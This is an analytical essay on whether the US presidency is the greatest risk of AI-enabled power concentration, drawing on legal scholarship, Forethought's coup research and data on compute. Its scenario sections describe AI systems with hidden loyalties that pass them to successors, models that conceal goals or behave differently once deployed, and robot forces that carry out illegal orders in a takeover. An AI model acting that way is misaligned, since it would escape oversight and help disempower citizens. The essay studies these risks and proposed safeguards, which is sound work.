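# The case that the United States executive branch is the foremost risk of AI-enabled power concentration

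## The claim and its premises

AI-enabled power concentration is the use of artificial intelligence by one person or a small group to gain power that other institutions can no longer check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy, identifies leaders of the top AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt it. A narrower claim is that the foremost risk is the United States executive branch, meaning the president and the departments, agencies, military and intelligence services that answer to the president. The most advanced AI companies operate under American law, and a president has ways to command them, buy from them and punish them that nobody else has.

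The claim concerns the office of the president, which either party can win. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to reach the federal workforce "in this administration or a future one".

### How American government divides power

The drafters of the 1787 Constitution had lived under George III and did not want anyone to hold all the power of the state. They gave Congress the power to make laws and control spending, the president the power to carry out laws and command the armed forces, and the courts the power to decide cases. Then they made these powers overlap. A president can veto a bill, the Senate must approve the president's judges and senior officials, judges can strike down what the other two branches do, and Congress can remove a president or a judge by supermajority. *Separation of Powers* (2016), a Congressional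 Research Service primer for members of Congress, treats conflict between the branches as intended. The fifty states also have their own legislatures, courts and police, and they run elections, including federal ones.

These overlapping powers restrain a president only if the other branches use them, and members of Congress often have reasons not to. The Congressional Research Service explains that a representative may sensibly prefer a policy win this year to the long-run standing of the institution. A representative may also belong to the president's party and, as one voice among hundreds, may doubt that defending Congress is part of the job. The presidency has much less of this problem because one person holds the office.

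A separate, older argument concerns who is in charge within the executive branch. Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president. Supporters of the unitary executive theory read this to mean that the president controls the whole branch and can dismiss the officials who run it. Congress has often assumed otherwise, creating agencies whose heads a president could fire only for neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court accepted that arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, but overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

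The majority argued that presidential control keeps officials accountable. If officials answer to the president and the president answers to voters, voters know whom to blame, whereas nobody is responsible when power is spread over a committee. Justice Sotomayor, for the dissenters, replied that the Constitution contains no clause about removal and that the founders' views were far more mixed than the majority allowed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court protected the governors of the Federal Reserve the same day, in a separate case, and left the position of ordinary civil servants unclear. Gillian Metzger, who teaches administrative law at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees, though other precedents still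 protect them.

The unitary executive theory is about who controls the executive branch, not how much the branch may do, so a person can hold it without favoring powerful presidents. Saikrishna Prakash, for example, has defended the theory for three decades but, as Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) notes, has recently been warning about the growth of executive power and a culture of presidential lawlessness.

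### Coups, gradual takeovers and strong government

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power. On 11 September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses this coup as a precedent for sudden takeovers. Six months earlier Allende's coalition had won 44 per cent in congressional elections, up from 36 per cent in 1970, but that support did not protect him once the soldiers turned against him. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson borrowed an explanation of how coups work from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and don't want to shoot each other, so the plotters' main task is to convince every unit that the others have already accepted the new order. This explains why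 plotters rush to the radio station and how a minority of an army can carry out a coup.

In a gradual executive takeover, an elected leader removes the checks on his or her own power step by step, often by lawful-looking means. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to give the office more power, and there is no clear day on which democracy ends. Davidson's best example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Davidson calls this an "executive coup", an awkward term because many of the steps may be legal. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) notes that democratic erosion today "often proceeds through formally lawful channels". An incumbent can also stage a coup in the strict sense, by sending troops to shut the legislature, and a gradual takeover may end that way.

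Ordinary strong government can look alarming, so how much a leader does is a poor test of power concentration. The test should be whether others can still overrule the leader and remove him from office. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country. *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein's 2025 lecture on AI and the presidency, cites this as an emergency power that Congress had handed over in advance through the Trading with the Enemy Act. The legal basis was weak, since the Act was a wartime law, and Congress passed a statute within days to ratify what Roosevelt had done. But Congress could have refused. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Humphrey's Executor* over his firing of a trade commissioner, and in 1936 he had to face the voters.

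Davidson reads the historical record as showing that mature democracies have resisted military coups well and gradual takeovers less well. A gradual takeover is therefore the greater worry for the United States, and using AI-run forces could be its last step.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in order, the case runs like this:

1. The leading AI companies, or labs, are within the executive's reach. They are American companies, so their staff, their offices and much of their equipment fall under laws that the executive enforces.
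2. The executive can obtain their models, by buying them, by legal compulsion or by pressure.
3. AI would let the executive act without the many people whose cooperation it now needs.
4. Past presidents have misused powers of this kind.
5. The present checks on the president are too weak or too slow.
6. No rival actor combines these advantages.

The argument depends most on its third premise, the one about AI. Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, points out that a president nominally directs nearly three million employees but has never been able to do so in practice. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, coming from the army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein concludes that the real limit on presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional". Employees refuse orders, leak information or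 work slowly. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib all became public because somebody inside talked. They expect that AI systems built for obedience and secrecy would do none of this unless the law required it.

Soldiers are the extreme case. Davidson thinks a president who wanted help with an illegal takeover would get very little from today's American military, whose members are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be. Military robots would have whatever loyalties people programmed into them, and he says it might be entirely legal under current law to program them to follow the commander-in-chief.

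Proponents of the argument disagree about how capable the AI must be. Rozenshtein told the law professor Jack Goldsmith, in an interview for Executive Functions, that he meant the AI of the next three to five years, and in his lecture he maintained that today's tools would be enough for much of what he described. Forethought's scenarios require systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and most also require those systems to be installed in government and the military. The premise therefore has a modest version, in which a president soon gains much tighter control of the civil service, and a drastic version, in which a president can do without human supporters altogether. Evidence for the modest version is easier to find, but it doesn't establish the drastic one.

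O'Keefe and colleagues also raise an objection to their own argument. Bureaucratic friction stops presidents from breaking the law, but it also stops them from doing what voters elected them to do, so they write that an executive strengthened by AI is "not inherently problematic". An obedient AI bureaucracy threatens the republic only if someone would misuse it and no one could stop them, so the argument depends on its claims about past misuse and weak checks.

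Those two claims are somewhat in tension. Presidents of both parties have misused power. Franklin Roosevelt's government interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court allowed it. Richard Nixon's presidency produced the Watergate scandal. But Nixon resigned, and the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies that followed, led to what Rozenshtein calls real constraints on surveillance. Anyone using this history to show that presidents abuse power has to explain why the correction would fail next time. One answer is that automated government action could be finished before a judge can order it to stop. Another is that the institutions are in worse shape now than in the 1970s. History alone can't settle either claim, because both are about the present.

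Access to models may be the least demanding part of the case. According to Rozenshtein, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, used Meta's Llama 2 in early 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email. Meta had released the model openly, so it couldn't refuse. A freely available model is enough for monitoring staff, but it can't provide the exclusive advantage that Forethought worries about, because everyone else has it too. For that, a president would need frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and would have to keep others from getting it.

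### What "foremost" requires

Calling the executive branch the foremost risk means ranking it above all other actors, based on how likely each is to concentrate power with AI and how bad the result would be. That likelihood depends on both an actor's intent and how well placed it is to act.

Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* offers a usable threshold for severity, with three conditions: AI must enable an actor to acquire power, the actor must use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become entrenched. A president who used AI to spy on opponents and then lost the next election would have committed a serious abuse but fallen well short of this threshold.

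The country where a takeover is most likely may also not be the one where it would do the most harm. Davidson considers China and Russia at "very large risk" of an executive coup, because their leaders have already concentrated much of the power in their own hands, but he calls the United States the most important case. A takeover in China might mostly entrench the existing system, whereas one in the United States would end a democracy, and Forethought argues that whoever seized the country at the frontier of AI might go on to dominate the rest of the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover has a 30 per cent chance in China and a 5 per cent chance in the United States. The American case is then the greater risk only if its outcome would be more than six times as bad, and people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether it would be.

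The available estimates don't help rank the executive branch against other risks. Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10 per cent, but called the figure "very made up". It covers takeovers by company leaders as well as by a president, and he didn't say how much of the risk came from each.

If company leaders turn out to be the bigger threat, the claim is false, but a president is no less able to misuse AI, and safeguards against a president are worth just as much. The claim could also be true even if every such threat is remote. In her problem profile *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Rose Hadshar notes that democracies rarely slide all the way to dictatorship and that mature ones almost never suffer coups. She thinks advanced AI could change this, but that is a forecast about conditions nobody has yet seen.

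### Who argues for which part

None of these writers defends all six premises. Rozenshtein comes closest. He describes five mechanisms by which AI would expand the president's power, but he doesn't compare the president with company heads or foreign rulers. He also thinks AI could make government services faster and less biased, and he says the country is still choosing the outcome. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the branches of government, starting from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts.

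Forethought includes heads of state on its list of three but doesn't rank them first. It considers leaders inside AI projects the greatest risk for one of the main dangers it identifies, AI systems secretly loyal to a single person. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is himself one of those leaders. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports his warning to democratic governments in general, in which he argues that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

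In Hadshar's illustrative scenario, power shifts away from the government and towards AI company executives. Washington combines all American AI development into one secret project, governed by a council of officials and lab executives. The leading company holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president tries to block that company's merger with a rival, the council's economic models forecast collapse and the proposal fails. A few years later, the executives could seize control of the council whenever they liked. The companies are fictional and Hadshar has no real actor in mind, but the scenario illustrates how a government can centralise AI and still lose control of it.

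Davidson saw points on both sides when pressed to compare the risk from a president with the risk from a company. A company has exclusive access to its own best models from the start, while a president would have to intervene heavily to get it. But a company that wanted AI loyal to itself in the army would have to hide that loyalty from every tester, possibly for years. A president could openly ask for loyal AI and claim that the commander-in-chief was entitled to it.

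## How AI could enlarge a president's power

The federal government has always had more legal power than it has had the staff to use. Congress and the agencies have produced thousands of criminal statutes and a vast body of regulation, and no administration has come close to enforcing them all. Rozenshtein argues that AI would let a president use far more of this power without any change in the law. He describes five mechanisms. Four (emergency powers, near-total enforcement, mass messaging and secret security systems) expand what a president can do. The fifth, a model of the president's preferences, tightens control over the officials who carry out the president's decisions.

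### Old powers with fewer practical limits

Presidents draw emergency powers from both Article II, as Lincoln did when he blockaded Southern ports, and statutes such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. Judges usually defer to the president, and the Supreme Court upheld both Lincoln's blockade and the first Trump administration's travel ban. Rozenshtein argues that these powers were limited in practice because emergencies were rare and temporary, and that AI would remove this limit by letting foreign attackers threaten power grids and banks continuously. In his example, a president responds to a cyberattack by having AI monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions, and the monitoring continues long after the attack ends.

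But more than forty declared emergencies were already running when he spoke in October 2025, so presidents hardly need AI to make an emergency permanent. AI would give them the workforce to act on one. Judges don't always defer to the president. Trump had based many of his tariffs on the Economic Powers Act, and in 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not authorize tariffs.

Near-total enforcement is a bigger change. Prosecutors and agencies choose their cases because they have too few people to pursue them all, and this leaves room for mercy and common sense. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court made decisions not to enforce a law largely unreviewable, partly because agencies must ration their resources. Software that could detect every violation and draft every charge would remove the need to choose. Rozenshtein expects a president to argue that the constitutional duty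 to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" permits total enforcement, or even requires it. Punishment would then be much harsher than Congress intended, because legislators set penalties assuming that most minor cases would go unpunished.

A president who enforced every law against everyone would anger supporters as well as opponents, which is some protection against full enforcement. Forethought worries more about selective enforcement, in which a government uses cheap AI labour to go after its political opponents. AI could find everyone's violations, and officials could then pursue only those of their opponents. A defendant who challenged the prosecution would have to prove that the government had singled him out on purpose. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Wayte v. United States* (1985), and defendants rarely meet it.

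The legal basis for mass messaging is the government speech doctrine, under which the First Amendment limits the government's control over other people's speech but not over its own. Officials can therefore promote their policies as often as they like, though until now staff and money have limited how much they could say. Rozenshtein imagines a White House system that writes a different message for each voter during a scandal in 2027. A worried parent in Ohio reads that the congressional investigation threatens police funding, with fake local crime statistics attached, while her neighbour, a law student, reads that the investigation is a partisan witch hunt. Persuasion experiments can test how far such messages change minds. The doctrine does not cover everything in his scenario, in which the White House also gets social media companies to bury news of the investigation. Officials may try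 to persuade companies to do that, but in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) a unanimous Supreme Court held that they may not coerce them.

Rozenshtein describes secret AI security systems as a "double black box", a phrase he borrows from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. The inner box is a model whose decisions even its designers can't fully explain, and the outer box is the secrecy around national security. In his scenario, a foreign AI probes the controls of the eastern electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. An American military AI predicts an attack and, under authority that officials delegated in advance, disables the other country's air defences within three minutes. An officer learns of this at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders from CNN.

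Systems like this remove the time people need to decide, during which somebody might object or tell Congress. The law does little to prevent this, since judges decline to rule on many military questions they consider political, and the government can keep secret evidence out of court. These systems weaken Congress and the courts, but the president in this scenario didn't decide anything either. Such systems strengthen a president personally only if the president controls the rules that officials set beforehand.

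### A model of the president's wishes

Rozenshtein estimates that even a diligent president has time for only twenty or thirty major issues and has to leave everything else to officials. He imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to clear their decisions with it, so that a wetlands permit or a rule on organic food came out as the president would probably have wanted. Aides would regularly show the president a sample of the model's decisions and use the president's reactions to correct it.

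The unitary executive theory provides the legal basis, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened it. In earlier cases, the Court reasoned that the president should oversee the execution of the laws because the whole nation elects him. Rozenshtein thinks this is a poor argument, but he points out that anyone who accepts it should welcome a machine that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions.

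In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith doubted that anyone could build a model of the president's preferences. He cited an American strike on a boat near Venezuela in September 2025, after which a commander ordered a second strike that Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted. Goldsmith questioned whether a model could have predicted that. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and that AI would help least with such prominent decisions. But he replied that the model only has to represent the president better than the current chain of subordinates does, and that it would matter most deep in the bureaucracy, where no political appointee is paying attention. He also fell back on the smaller claim that making the executive even 10 per cent more powerful would be a very big deal.

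Other lawyers expect the larger change in the presidency itself. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, describes an AI model that would advise the president privately, using data from every department. It would give the president a single view of what the whole government knows, which no staff can provide. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, notes that most restrictions on government AI are executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not obey. The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would still apply, and the law on presidential records probably would too. He also warns that a model that tends to flatter its user could leave the president in a dangerous echo chamber, so the president might become more powerful but worse informed.

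### AI that answers to one person

Forethought's three risk factors for a coup involve much more capable AI. One is a workforce of AI systems openly loyal to a single leader. In an illustrative scenario, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots then carry out illegal orders. This scenario is a more extreme version of Rozenshtein's model of presidential preferences, with AI replacing the human officials.

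AI could also have hidden loyalties. A developer might train a system to look neutral while serving one person, and then have it build the same loyalty into its successors. Researchers have made small demonstration models that conceal their goals until they can act on them. Forethought thinks company leaders are most likely to do this, so this risk adds less to the case against the presidency.

The remaining risk factor, exclusive access, could favour either a president or a company. Someone with sole control of AI that was far better than any other at hacking, strategy or weapons design could use it against the rest of the government. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president keeps the best hacking tools within a small circle of officials, uses them to seize the army's robots when the legislature opposes him, and then disbands the legislature.

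Models have improved a great deal since Forethought published these scenarios in April 2025, but the governments and armies that would have to adopt them change more slowly.

### What officials do that software might not

O'Keefe and colleagues identify four safeguards that weaken when software replaces officials, even without a coup. Officials can refuse an unlawful order, and the law protects employees who do, although presidents now have more freedom to dismiss senior officials. Employees who obey such an order may face prosecution under the next president, a threat that doesn't apply to software, which has no career or liberty to lose. Officials also have consciences, which may lead them to refuse.

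Officials also leak. Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance and the exposure of Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents let guns reach Mexican cartels, both came during the Obama administration. O'Keefe and colleagues expect officials to give AI their most controversial tasks because it will not leak.

A court can block a policy while an agency is still rolling it out. If AI agents finish the job in an hour, the people they harmed can only sue afterwards, and suing the federal government for damages is difficult. It may also be hard to know whom to sue, because an AI agent can act online without revealing that it works for the government. A politician whose accounts it hacked might never prove who was responsible.

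Some of this depends on how agencies set up the systems. Software can record every instruction it receives, and that log could be better evidence than an official's memory. But the executive branch would hold the log, and someone outside the branch would have to know it existed and be able to demand it.

### Penalising every visa overstay

Rozenshtein uses the example of a president who orders the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to find and penalise every foreign visitor who has stayed too long. The order would be lawful, because overstaying breaks immigration law. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Entry/Exit Overstay Report* (2025), 538,548 of the 46.7 million visits by air and sea that were due to end in fiscal year 2024 became overstays. At the end of that year, 482,954 of these visitors appeared still to be in the country.

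With human staff, the order would soon meet delays and resistance. Analysts would compare passenger lists with arrival records, then check whether each person had obtained an extension or a new immigration status. Field officers would have to look for the rest, and government lawyers would have to bring cases against them. *Nonimmigrant Overstays* (Wilson, Bruno and colleagues, 2023), a study for Congress, reports that the authorities have pursued only a fraction of overstays, concentrating on people who seem to threaten national security or public safety. Told to pursue everyone, managers would ask which cases mattered most. Some officers would quietly drop the case of a student whose university had lost the paperwork, and someone might warn a reporter that the list was full of mistakes. Lawyers could bring a complaint before a judge while the government had yet to contact most people on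 the list.

If the order went to AI agents instead, one for each person, they would search travel, immigration and student records overnight, work out probable addresses, write the notices and cancel the visas. By morning, nearly half a million people would have penalties against them. No lawyer would have read a file, and no officer would have had the chance to drop a case or call a reporter.

Many of those penalties could be wrong. By 6 February 2025, about four months after the fiscal year ended, the number of people who appeared still to be in the country had fallen to 427,204. The other 55,750 had left or become permanent residents, and some of them may have been entitled to stay. *Analysis of DHS Overstay Report* (2025), from the National Foundation for American Policy, reports that the suspected overstay rate for students and exchange visitors in fiscal year 2023 fell by 42 per cent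 over fifteen months as the department updated its records. An AI agent can read records faster than any analyst, but it would still miss an extension that another office hasn't entered yet.

AI couldn't deport half a million people overnight, because arrests need officers, detention needs beds, and many removals need a hearing before an immigration judge. But it could almost instantly carry out any step that only requires changing a database, such as cancelling a visa or refusing a benefit. The president would also have a list of names and addresses far longer than officers could ever work through, and could decide whose homes they visited first.

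DHS already has some of the parts. The American Immigration Council's *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System* reports that the system will help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decide whom to remove first, with priority for violent criminals and people who have overstayed. Palantir, a data analysis company, also supplies a tool called ELITE. The government technology site FedScoop reports that ELITE uses generative AI to pull information from warrants and criminal records, and 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* describes a map of potential targets with a "confidence score" for each address. Officers still choose the location and make the arrests, so this falls well short of the imagined order. But it speeds up finding people, which used to limit how many people officers could pursue.

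### How much AI the government uses

The 2025 edition of the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) yearly inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI in government. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the increase as 105 per cent, from 1,757 the year before, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives it as 69 per cent, based on a larger total for 2024. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mostly because it began reporting research projects, though the rest of the government still added about a thousand.

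The inventory omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which matter most to any argument about coups, and AI projects run through the Department of Government Efficiency. Counting entries is also a poor way to measure power, since a tool for sorting scientific images can count as much as one that selects people for investigation. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), about half the entries, 1,818, had reached at least the pilot stage.

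Federal agencies' use of AI has grown under both parties. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that uses of generative AI at eleven agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while Joe Biden was president. By 2025, according to OMB's Eric Ueland, more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

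Ueland also suggested using AI to check that agencies act in line with "presidential direction and presidential intent". This is close to Rozenshtein's model of the president's preferences, and the government has taken a first step towards it. The Administration for Children and Families, which funds child welfare and family programmes, has separate tools that check grants and job descriptions for conflicts with Trump's executive orders against diversity programmes. These tools look for violations of a few published orders and don't predict what the president would think about a new question. Still, checking grants for forbidden content now takes far fewer willing employees than it did when they had to read every grant.

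Safeguards haven't kept up. OMB requires risk checks, such as testing and monitoring, for "high-impact" uses, those whose output is "the principal basis" for a significant decision. The Biden administration's test was broader, covering AI that significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses in 2025 and found that more than 85 per cent of those in operation lacked some of the required risk information. Agencies can also decide that a use isn't high-impact. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports that DHS did this with ELITE on the grounds that officers don't rely mainly on its output. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter rules too, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal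 hiring* (2026).

Some agencies now let AI work with little supervision. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported that nearly 200 AI agents were running autonomously at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces. Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department official, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). He wanted the agents to have minimal privileges and constant monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep people involved. Rojas's reasons were budgetary, which suggests that human checks could disappear without any president setting out to remove them.

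### Is a more obedient government bad?

Goldsmith was very sceptical that the government could build Rozenshtein's system within three to five years, and Rozenshtein agreed that it couldn't do so on the scale he had imagined. Brookings supports them. Agencies begin planning their budgets a year and a half before the money arrives, by which time a model may be obsolete, and contractors are involved in 72 per cent of the AI uses that reach full operation. But these obstacles slow adoption more than they prevent it. Rozenshtein thinks it would already be easy to have a model score every asylum application, and a president could set it to reject or accept nearly everyone. Such routine decisions are most of what agencies do, so a president would gain a lot from automating a few kinds of them.

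Goldsmith also objected on democratic grounds. Voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, so he asked why it is dangerous for officials to do what the president wants, as long as they obey the law. Presidents since Jefferson have tried to bring the bureaucracy under control. Rozenshtein answered that people should imagine the same power in the hands of the politician they most dislike. He added that a balance between the president, Congress and career officials may express the public's will better than the president alone. That answer won't persuade anyone who thinks elections are a sufficient check, but Goldsmith's condition that officials obey the law still has to be enforced.

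Congress and the courts could use AI too. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether it could help legislators draft a bipartisan response to an abuse within days, or give judges enough technical knowledge to rely less on the government's experts. They still expect the executive to gain most, because it has more tasks to automate and one person in charge. Faster drafting wouldn't give members of Congress a reason to confront a president of their own party.

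### AI that follows the law

One remedy is to build AI agents that serve their bosses faithfully but refuse to do anything illegal. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls a government staffed by AI that lacks this refusal a government of "AI henchmen". It proposes that the law give AI agents duties about as broad as a person's and require developers to build agents that keep to them. Earlier schemes of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code, but current models can read the statutes, look up relevant cases and ask a lawyer when a case is hard. The paper argues that punishing an agent's owner afterwards is not enough, particularly in government, where officials and the state often have immunity. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for proof that an agent will obey the law, even when instructed not to,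 before it exercises any government power.

The proposal would stop only some abuses. An agent built this way should refuse to hack a rival politician, but it would have no reason to refuse the order to penalise every overstay, since that order is lawful. The law can also be unclear, and Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. A model that obeys the law in testing may also behave differently once an agency gives it real work. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines technical doubts about the proposal along with its legal foundations. Even some supporters are cautious. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea as "a plausibly desirable form of AI technology".

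Enforcement is the hardest part. The executive would buy the agents, set them up and test them, and its own Justice Department would prosecute violations. The executive would also have a large say in what the law means. An executive order of February 2025 makes the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on executive branch employees, and a president could require AI agents to accept those interpretations. An agent might then carry out an illegal order believing, so far as it has beliefs, that the order was legal.

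Congress could refuse to pay for any AI agent that outsiders hadn't tested, though a president could veto the bill and an agency could claim a national security exemption. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest studying agents that comply automatically with court orders and report abuses directly to Congress, which would move part of the enforcement outside the executive. Rozenshtein proposes an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and clearance to examine classified systems. He also warns that agencies can capture the inspectors who oversee them.

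## Where the leading AI companies and their computing power sit, and who owns them

To run a government on AI, a president needs advanced models and the compute to run them, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Most of the world's compute is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The earlier *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered known supercomputers rather than shipments, put the American share at about 75 per cent and China's at 15. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, put the European Union's share below 5 per cent.

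The largest data centres are American too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in early November, at about 1,037 megawatts. By the end of the month, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, had overtaken it with 1,246 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. These estimates can easily be off by a third, which makes the order at the top uncertain but not the lead over other regions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

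The United States' lead in computing power could still shrink. North America accounted for 64 per cent of the power capacity in new proposals for giant data centres in the first half of 2026, down from 80 per cent in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the returns on a data centre in ten countries and found that how quickly it could start running mattered more than electricity prices or taxes. The United States ranked second, behind the United Arab Emirates, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth.

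The five companies that use the most compute to develop frontier AI are also American. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Federal law would cover them in any state. Most of the computers the leading labs use belong to others. The table combines the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the ownership data in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

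| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

Anthropic will depend for years on the companies that rent it computing power. When it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). An official who wanted to hurt Anthropic could therefore put pressure on suppliers such as Amazon or Google. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a government that could command these five companies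 would control most of the supply. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading labs, so control of the labs alone would leave a great deal of capacity in other hands.

### What jurisdiction gives a government

Jurisdiction is a government's authority to make rules for people and property and to enforce them, by force if necessary. Federal prosecutors can make a lab's employees testify before a grand jury, and federal agents can arrest them. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, and the executive can revoke their visas. With a warrant, agents can search an office or data centre, seize the hardware and copy its data.

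The most valuable thing they could copy is a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the company's help. This makes an AI company easier to expropriate than a steelmaker, whose mills need thousands of workers to run. A new owner would still need the researchers, who could resign, to build the next model.

The location of an AI lab and its computers determines which governments could enforce an order to hand over a model. France can fine an American lab or bar it from the French market, but it can't send police to a data centre in Indiana. Whether a US president may legally give such an order depends on statutes such as the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on defence supplies. A prosecutor could not use a search warrant to obtain a chatbot for the White House, because judges issue warrants for evidence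 of a crime.

### Where American reach stops

American companies also build abroad. Epoch tracks large sites in Johor, Malaysia, and OpenAI has a Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American cloud company must answer an American warrant for a customer's stored files even if the server is in another country. But the host government can seize the building and the chips or cut off the electricity. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that the Emirati and Saudi deals differ significantly in how much operational control the American side keeps. Other states can interfere too, and Iran's military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE.

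Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law protects many of its researchers from an American official, though not Google itself.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all of the computing power behind leading models comes from chips made by a single company in Taiwan. A US president can't order a Taiwanese factory to deliver, and a war over the island could stop the supply. Losing that supply would slow new construction, but the chips already installed, most of which are in the United States, would keep running.

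None of these limits does much to protect Americans from their own president. A president who wanted to automate the civil service or watch opponents would have more than enough compute in the United States. Foreign data centres and factories would matter more to a president who wanted exclusive access to the best AI.

Published models are a stronger limit on exclusive access. After a developer releases a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, a court could order an American company to stop distributing them, but copies would already be on computers around the world. The best open-weight models now come from China and trail the strongest American models by some months. Congress, a state government or a newspaper could download one and have capable AI that the president could not switch off.

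How much protection this gives depends on how much a lead of a few months matters. In 2023 it might have meant a slightly better chatbot. If progress keeps accelerating, it could decide whose systems can break into whose networks, the kind of advantage Forethought's coup scenarios rely on. Labs also finish models before they sell them, so a president with early access to those models would be further ahead than public comparisons suggest.

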